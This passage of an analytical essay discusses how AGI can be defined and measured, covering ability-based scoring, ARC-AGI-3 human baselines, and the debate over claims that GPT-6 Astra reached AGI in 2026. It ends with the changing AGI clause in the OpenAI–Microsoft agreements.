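GPT-5's speed score is low for a system that reads far faster than any person, because reading speed is worth only 1 point, however fast the system is, and GPT-5 was slow or unable to respond in tests that involved images, sounds or a mouse. More generally, a system can't make up for a weakness in one area by being far better than people in another.

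These figures are now old. In August 2026 the project page for *A Definition of AGI* still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. A model like Astra, which is very good at learning hidden rules from feedback, would be unlikely to score zero for adaptation. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), Adam Khoja, a co-author of the definition, gave a 50 percent chance of a score of at least 95 by the end of 2028 and an 80 percent chance by the end of 2030.

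Chollet had warned against this approach in 2019. He thought psychologists' lists of abilities were too disputed, and perhaps too human-centred, to serve as a strict template for AI. He also wanted to leave out abilities that people acquire through experience, such as reading and writing, because a system that learns efficiently could pick them up. GPT-5 earned 29 of its 57 points from knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics. But an adult who knew nothing and couldn't read would be unable to do most human jobs, even if they learned quickly. A test of what a system can do now should therefore count acquired abilities.

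### How to combine the ten scores

Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that weighting the abilities equally is a choice. GPT-5 would score 97 percent if only knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics counted, but 27 percent if only the three kinds of memory did. They also warn that a system could reach 90 percent overall with no long-term memory storage, which would severely limit what it could do. They recommend publishing a system's score on each ability alongside the total.

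*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) suggests a different way to combine the scores. It argues that a severe weakness in one ability usually impairs a person's life as a whole, so such a weakness should also count heavily against a machine. The measure uses a range of averages that penalize low scores to different degrees. GPT-5's ordinary average is 57 percent, but its geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of its ten scores, is zero because one of the scores is zero.

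A total of zero seems too low for a system that can do so much, and it would jump if GPT-5 gained even slight long-term memory. But the point is sound, since many jobs need several abilities at once.

A weakness also matters less if the system can work around it. Developers can give a model a very long text or a search tool in place of a memory. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and think they create an illusion of generality. But people use notebooks, and most definitions of general intelligence are about achieving goals, whatever the method. A better reason to discount these workarounds is that they often fail. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that long texts take a lot of computation to process and don't work for tasks that take days or weeks. Astra's games show that keeping earlier reasoning can be enough for a short task, but they don't test tasks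 that last for weeks.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) also points out that the definition is clear about the comparison group but doesn't specify whether a system has to perform well on its own initiative or only when prompted. An assistant that can plan a trip when asked would get the same marks as one that notices the need for a trip.

### Levels instead of a percentage

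Some researchers prefer broad grades to a single percentage. Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed "levels of AGI" in 2023. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) explains that their scheme grades a system's breadth separately from its performance. The performance levels are based on percentiles, the share of people a system outperforms.

Grading the two separately avoids the confusion that Agüera y Arcas described. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's five-level scale of generality is more detailed than a single line between narrow and general AI, but someone still has to decide which tasks belong at each level.

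Percentiles are easy to understand, but they stop at 100. A system slightly better than the best person and one a million times better would both score 100. This doesn't matter to someone who wants to know whether a machine has reached the human level, but it matters a great deal under the universal-benchmark reading, in which most of the scale may lie above human performance.

### Which humans?

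A percentile also has meaning only relative to a particular population. A program that beats 90 percent of adults at chess might lose to most members of a chess club. The other tests have the same problem, although their designers handle it in different ways.

The ARC Prize Foundation says that people can solve 100 percent of its games, meaning that at least two people solved each one. This doesn't imply that a typical person can solve them all. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* includes results for the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones. All ten people who played one of these games completed it, but only 2 of the 14 who played another did. Across all 25, people completed the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42 percent.

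The baseline is therefore more demanding than the performance of the median person, because it is the median only among people who completed a level and excludes those who got stuck. No individual tried all 135 games. A system that completes nearly every level at this pace does better than a typical participant, so Astra's lead over ordinary people is probably larger than the difference in action counts.

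The foundation also changed its baseline after the first version of the test. It had originally used the second-best player on each level, but on at least one level, a lucky early choice could determine who got the lowest count. Switching to the median and changing the maximum score per level together raised scores by about half a percentage point. The effect was small because the leading models were so far below human level. The choice of baseline can matter much more in other tests.

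Hendrycks and colleagues' "well-educated adult" is also an unusual person. They explain that a score of 100 percent represents someone who has mastered all ten abilities, which takes more than a college degree. Many graduates would lose points on calculus or musical judgement. The sample questions are in English and assume some familiarity with European and American history, so an equally capable adult in another country could score lower. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest adapting the tests to other languages and cultures, which would help but would produce several human standards instead of one.

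A human standard can still be useful. A test's designer can name the group of people it is based on and publish their results, as ARC Prize has done for the public games. Readers can then see whether a claim of "human-level" performance refers to most people, to experts or to the best person at each task.

### Do abilities go together in machines?

Because people's abilities are correlated, a few tests can predict a lot about a person. It isn't obvious that machines follow the same pattern.

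Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, looked for a general factor of intelligence (g) in language models by treating each model as a person and each benchmark as a test. Across 19 models with results on five benchmarks, a single factor explained 90 percent of the variation in scores. In people, the figure is typically 40 to 60 percent. Ilić and Gignac had earlier found 66 percent across 591 models.

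This may not mean that models have an even stronger general factor than people do. Krakauer points out that newer models are better than older ones at nearly everything, which would produce strong correlations even if the abilities had little to do with one another. Developers also train models on similar data and try to improve their results on the same benchmarks. When Krakauer compared only models from the same period, using four benchmarks, the figure was 92 percent for 2023 and early 2024 but 64 percent for models released from September 2024. The last group had only four models, so the drop may be due to chance.

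Even a strong general factor wouldn't mean that any single model has balanced abilities. Correlations show that a model with a better score on one benchmark tends to have better scores on others, but not how its mathematics or memory compares with a person's. In a person, skill at calculus is good evidence that they can remember yesterday's conversation, but GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing memories.

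Hendrycks and colleagues avoid much of this problem by testing each ability separately. But their list of abilities comes from a theory about how people differ from one another. An ability that every healthy adult has to the same degree wouldn't produce any differences, so the statistical methods behind the theory couldn't detect it. If a machine lacked such an ability, a test based on the theory could miss this. Hendrycks and colleagues add questions about common sense, which reduces the risk but can't eliminate it.

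### Why a full score doesn't prove AGI

Human-based tests leave out whatever people can't do. The ARC Prize Foundation revised or rejected games that fewer than two testers could finish, so the final set can't show whether a machine can learn things that people can't. That is the right choice if human performance defines general intelligence, but under the universal definition the games cover a tiny part of the possible environments, and a perfect score is little evidence of how a machine would do in the rest.

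The games cover only a small part of human life. They have fixed rules, a definite end and no element of chance. Someone learning to run a restaurant has to deal with customers who change their minds, staff who leave and goals that conflict, and may not find out for a year whether a decision was right. ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It doesn't claim that Astra is an AGI, and it had said at launch that a perfect score wouldn't prove that a system was an AGI.

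The foundation is already working on harder tests, including ones for open-ended invention. This is consistent with its definition of AGI, though critics could call it moving the goalposts. By that definition, a machine isn't an AGI if people can easily learn something that it can't. When a machine becomes able to learn one of these things, a known gap closes, but others may remain.

The weakness of this approach is that no single test can show that a system is AGI. The best evidence would be that test designers kept looking for things people learn more efficiently than machines and stopped finding them. Designers now have less time between tests than they used to. ARC-AGI-1 remained difficult for AI systems for about five years, while the top score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.5 percent to 99.9 percent in about six months, partly because of the change of setup.

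## Current AI systems judged by each reading

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, the day ARC Prize published the model's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3. By the end of the weekend, the president of OpenAI and the chief executive of Nvidia had both said that AGI was here.

### The claims of September 2026

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters at the launch of GPT-6 Astra that people might one day date the arrival of AGI to about that time. "I think it might be about this model," he said, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He left users to decide whether Astra met their own definition. Three days later Jensen Huang, whose company made the chips OpenAI trained Astra on, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived".

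The AGI Society says that neither statement came with a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. This is true of Huang's post, but Brockman's position is less clear. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that Brockman used OpenAI's phrase "generally smarter than humans". It attributes the phrase to the company's charter, but the charter defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman called AGI "blurry" and said that people have their own definitions. His own rough criterion was whether a system can learn from its users and adapt to what they need, by whatever mechanism.

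Huang had already said in March that AGI existed, when the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him whether an AI could start a technology business and grow it until it was worth $1 billion (Fortune, 2026). This test can be checked, but passing it may not show generality, because a business can succeed by doing one thing well. On a later earnings call, Huang called the milestone senseless and said that AGI had already arrived for certain tasks (TechSpot, 2026). That claim is hard to reconcile with either reading, because a system limited to certain tasks isn't general.

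Huang's claim comes without a definition, so other people can't check it and have to rely on his judgement. Nvidia invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February, and that financial interest is a reason to rely on his judgement less, although, as The Next Web says, it doesn't make him wrong.

Others were more doubtful. Information Age reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" while also suggesting it was "sort of" here. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney asked what "smarter than humans" meant: which humans, at what, in which environments and with which tools. Anyone using Goertzel's formula has to answer most of these questions by choosing weights.

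Some people who agreed that AGI had arrived were using a much lower standard. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* describes the first of four stages as AI that can "act effectively within a specific domain under close supervision". This may help a company decide what to buy, but it leaves generality out of the definition.

### What testers had measured

Because the claims did not include a test, the AGI Society assessed Astra against tests that researchers had already proposed. Its report, dated 10 September, also collects Astra's scores on current benchmarks.

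Astra scored 97.6 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 57.2 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, which has difficult academic questions from many subjects. On tests that require carrying out work on a computer, it scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, 59.3 on Agents' Last Exam, 57.9 on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 41.4 on AutomationBench.

These percentages don't show whether Astra is above or below the human level. Benchmark designers often pick tasks that are hard for the best models, and a typical adult would score close to zero on FrontierMath. Comparing models with people requires testing both on the same tasks, as in ARC-AGI-3.

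The older proposals are more varied. Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, suggested that a machine should be able to walk into an unfamiliar house and make coffee, while Nilsson's standard was paid work. The Lovelace Test requires a system to create something its designers can't explain from the way they built it. For this test and Turing's imitation game, the AGI Society had to cite evidence from earlier GPT models. It also says that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some of the other proposed dimensions.

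One comparison on the list has a pass mark. Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher, had agreed on ten very different tasks and said that success at eight would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. Marcus referred to these tasks in his reply to Huang. This test has an advantage over most of the September debate because they chose the tasks and the pass mark before anyone knew the result.

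The AGI Society also warns against crediting one system with what another has done. A few days after Astra's launch, OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time. A more capable internal model found the proof, and Astra then helped formalize and verify it. The result is impressive evidence about AI in general, but it doesn't show that Astra could have found the proof.

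### The argument that human-level AI already exists

Seven months before Astra, the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen made a more careful case for the same conclusion. Their *Nature* commentary, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), answered yes. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their view that, "by reasonable standards", generally intelligent artificial systems exist.

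They don't rely on a single test. We normally decide that a person is intelligent by looking at various kinds of evidence, and they think we should treat machines the same way. Erika Johnson of UC San Diego describes their three tiers:

1. *Turing-test level*: basic literacy and adequate conversation.
2. *Expert level*: gold-medal results in academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
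3. *Superhuman level*: revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which few people ever make.

Chen and colleagues concluded that the leading language models had reached the first two tiers. They argued that a machine need not reach the third, since hardly any human does and we don't conclude that everyone else lacks general intelligence. They also considered many familiar features of human thinking inessential to general intelligence. The Navier–Stokes proof has since given AI a plausible claim to the third tier.

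One weakness of the comparison with how we judge people is that the tiers get harder without necessarily getting broader. An olympiad medal is good evidence of a person's other abilities but much weaker evidence of a machine's, as GPT-5's uneven results showed. Finding out whether a machine is general therefore requires testing many separate abilities, including those we would take for granted in a person.

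Chen and colleagues also assume that people have general intelligence. They describe the view that nobody has it as coherent, but set it aside as "too disconnected from most AI discourse" (quoted in *Does AI Already Have Human Level Intelligence?*, 2026, a set of notes on their article). So they don't answer Yann LeCun, who holds that view. Their assumption also commits them to something like the human-benchmark reading, because if ordinary people qualify as generally intelligent, a system can qualify without succeeding in every computable environment.

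*Turing cycles* (2026), a philosophical reply, objects that they slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI". This is harmless if AGI means general intelligence in a machine. But many readers will think of OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work, and a system could meet the expert tier without being able to do most paid work.

The article also criticizes sceptics who respond to every success by predicting failure at the next step, and there is some truth in this. Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini program, said earlier in 2026 that he would probably have called current models AGI if he had seen them seven years before. But he also thought that they still couldn't learn from experience, as The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* reports. Learning from experience was central to Wang's definition and to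 Legg and Hutter's long before language models existed, so sceptics didn't invent this requirement after the fact.

Before Astra, LeCun argued in the same article that real intelligence shows when someone solves a new problem without prior training. ARC-AGI-3 comes fairly close to testing this ability, and Astra did better than the human baseline on nearly every level. LeCun could still object that Astra had already been trained on an enormous amount of material, but his criterion no longer separates people from machines as clearly as it did.

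### Judging Astra by both readings

Different strengths and weaknesses of Astra matter under each reading. The table applies both readings to the evidence available in September 2026.

| | Human-benchmark reading | Universal-benchmark reading |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks done on a computer | Very strong, though unreliable at some kinds of work | Matter little |
| Physical tasks | Matter under some definitions; no results for Astra in the AGI Society's list of areas tested | Matter little |
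| Learning over time | Strong within a task; unclear over weeks or months | Matters a great deal |
| Environments unlike any human one | Don't count | Have most of the weight; no known results |

**Tasks done on a computer.** Brockman told Stratechery that Astra's main advance was in using computers. Earlier models usually needed a *connector*, software that links the AI to one program, and they couldn't use programs that had no way to connect. Astra can work from the screen with a keyboard and mouse, as a person does. OpenAI's examples include laying out a circuit board, building a 3D city and drafting a tax return from a wage statement. This makes Astra much broader under the human-benchmark reading, because it gives the model access to nearly any program people use.

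Brockman also said that OpenAI's staff had spent much of the year writing instructions for its models, and that some of these now made Astra's work worse. The model apparently found better methods by itself. This is only an anecdote from the company selling the model, but it is what one would expect from a system that generalizes well.

Genewein and colleagues' standard is to match the median human on most cognitive tasks, and Astra probably meets it for short tasks on a computer. Hassabis's standard is harder to meet because it covers nearly every cognitive task, so Astra would fail if there were even one large group of ordinary tasks it couldn't do. Walsh's eight-year-old is a challenge to this stricter standard, but a few trivial failures wouldn't matter much if a system only has to do "most" tasks.

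Success with human software adds little to a system's score on the universal scale, because spreadsheets and tax forms take long programs to simulate and so have tiny weights.

The AGI Society lists the areas in which people had evaluated Astra: reasoning, computer use, browsing, software engineering, cybersecurity, science and professional work. None is physical. This is a gap under some human-centred definitions but not others, since several leave out physical skills. A machine that couldn't cook, lay bricks or look after patients would fall well short of Nilsson's standard, because people get paid to do such work.

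Specialized machines do some physical work well. The AGI Society cites research comparing the crash rates of Waymo's driverless cars with those of human drivers. But those results belong to Waymo's system, so, like the Navier–Stokes proof, they can't count towards Astra's generality. They would count for someone who, like Goldfeder and colleagues, doesn't require one machine to do everything.

The universal-benchmark reading has no separate category for physical tasks. A robot's camera images are observations and its motor commands are actions, as in any other environment. A stranger's kitchen is one very complicated environment among infinitely many, and failing to make coffee there would lower a system's score by too little to measure.

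**Learning over time.** Stratechery's interviewer suggested that AGI might require a model that keeps learning after its training ends. Current models compensate by writing notes and reading them later. Brockman thinks it doesn't matter whether a memory is stored in the model's weights or in a file, as long as the system behaves as though it had learned. He said that notes had worked far better than people expected two years earlier.

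This is reasonable if general intelligence is about performance, and it fits the ARC-AGI-3 results, where Astra did much better once it could keep its earlier reasoning. But a person plays one of these games for minutes, while a new employee learns over months which customers are difficult and which colleague to ask about what. Much of this would be hard to put into notes, and none of the scores above measures whether a model can improve at a job in this way.

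Learning over time matters even more under the universal reading, because the Legg-Hutter score counts rewards without a time limit. An agent that stops improving loses all the extra rewards that further improvement would have earned. Genewein and colleagues would also judge a training method on the system's average performance over its whole lifetime, so Astra's clumsy first attempts during training would count. By this standard, a system that must train on a large part of the internet to become competent is much less impressive than its final test results suggest.

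The games in ARC-AGI-3 are unfamiliar, but people designed them for people. The AIQ test would be a better sample of environments unlike any human one. However, there seem to be no AIQ results for language models or for typical people, so we can't say whether Astra is above or below the human level on this scale.

Astra might do well by writing a simple learning program, such as a Q-learner, letting it play and copying its choices. Anyone who runs such a test will have to decide beforehand whether the computer counts as part of the agent. If it does, the resulting score would be Astra's. Otherwise, the test would show only what Astra can work out unaided, much as we don't credit a chess player with moves from a chess program.

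Astra has a good claim to general intelligence under the more lenient human-centred definitions and a weak one under those that include physical work or learning on the job. There is hardly any evidence either way under the universal definition. Goertzel, who has used the model, told Musser that it does only things he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacks a creative spark.

### One scale from the median human to AIXI

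Genewein and colleagues combine both readings in a scale that runs from the median human (AGI) through artificial superintelligence (ASI) to AIXI. They don't specify a Legg-Hutter score for AGI or ASI, because they think that on a continuum the two only need to be clearly far apart. A system that equalled human experts at everything, without surpassing them, would fall between AGI and ASI.

They expect progress along the scale to be uneven. They also expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks, because current models already are. Their report mentions the Navier–Stokes proof but describes current models as "not yet general enough". Legg and Hutter, who defined universal intelligence, co-wrote the report, yet it uses a human standard and stops short of Huang's conclusion.

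Comparing machines with humans is also difficult because people become more capable as their tools improve. A mathematician with a library can do more than one without, and a mathematician with Astra can do more still. If "human performance" includes whatever tools people currently have, machines might never surpass it. In the extreme case, people could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and asking it to do the task.

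This is why Genewein and colleagues compare AGI with individuals today, but limit the experts that an ASI must beat to the technology of 2010. Some cutoff is necessary, and although the year is arbitrary, 2010 is early enough that the experts couldn't use modern AI. An ASI should also be faster than the experts, perhaps by a factor of ten.

An alternative definition of ASI is a system that does just as well alone as with a large group of people helping. This "human obsolescence" test was considered but rejected, partly because it could be much harder to pass. People who work with AI may keep adding something long after the AI has overtaken people working without it.

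Their scale depends on assuming, without proof, that systems much better than people at human tasks will also have much higher Legg-Hutter scores. Their ASI must excel across virtually all tasks "of human interest and activity", but those tasks have very little weight in the universal average, so a system could pass the test for superintelligence and hardly raise its Legg-Hutter score.

The assumption may still be roughly right, because finding patterns and planning ahead are useful almost everywhere. The assumption would be safer if the weights favoured human interests from the start, an option they mention, but then AIXI would be the endpoint only if it used the same weights. They say they don't use the Legg-Hutter score literally, and the scale does work better for picturing how far intelligence might extend than for measuring it.

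### What changes in practice

People who think of AGI as a threshold will want to know when it arrived. Brockman said OpenAI once expected a moment that everyone would recognize, but "it hasn't played out like that at all". He now thinks either Astra or the model just before or after it will cross most people's threshold. Altman said people at OpenAI talk more about a "continuous ramp of superintelligence" than about whether AGI is here. If AGI is a continuum, the launch of Astra is one more step, and it makes more sense to ask how large that step was than when AGI arrived.

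For many practical purposes, the continuum is more useful. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed piece of AI work falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. Even if no later model were more capable, the effect on jobs and science could be enormous, whether or not anyone had called the original model an AGI.

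The choice of reading also affects what researchers try to improve. Those who want AI to match people should look for tasks that people can do and models can't, then work on those. OpenAI's work on computer use fits this approach. Someone who wants a higher universal score would spend less effort on office software and more on methods that learn quickly from little data in any setting.

Those aims overlap in places. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should be more compact than a person, read far less and still learn and reason much better. Such progress would help under either definition, but the resulting system could score worse than Astra on most benchmarks for several years, because the benchmarks measure knowledge and skill regardless of how the system acquired them.

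### When a contract refers to AGI

For several years, a great deal of money depended on the definition of AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces a provision in the two companies' agreements that would have ended Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI existed. When the companies became partners in 2019, OpenAI offered to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies".

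OpenAI's charter defined AGI in a way that is difficult to apply. Rebecca Johnson points out that what counts as "economically valuable work" depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. If nurses' pay doubled, nursing would become a larger share of economically valuable work, and a machine that couldn't nurse might no longer count as an AGI, even though it hadn't changed.

Under a 2023 agreement, which the press reported a year later, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This financial test is easier to apply than the charter's definition, but it has little to do with generality. A narrow system that was extremely good at designing drugs might pass, and a very general system might fail if rivals could copy it cheaply.

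In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. The panel would still have needed a standard for what counts as AGI. The universal definition couldn't have provided one, because nobody can calculate a system's score and the scores have no natural cut-off below AIXI's.

The terms changed again on 27 April 2026. Microsoft now has a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft no longer pays a revenue share to OpenAI. The announcement doesn't mention AGI, and Willison concludes that the clause is no longer in force.

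In September, reporters asked Brockman, OpenAI's president, whether the company was formally declaring AGI. He replied that the term was no longer a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report quoted by M.G. Siegler. Under the 2025 terms, a formal declaration would have gone to an expert panel, and Microsoft could have lost its exclusive rights. By September, Brockman could welcome reporters to the AGI era without affecting the contract.

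The charter's mission, to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, still depends on what "AGI" means. If it means matching people, OpenAI may soon have to treat AGI as built and concentrate on who benefits, but if it means generality over all environments, there will always be more to build. This vagueness is less of a problem in a mission than in a contract, and the new agreement avoids it by using calendar dates.
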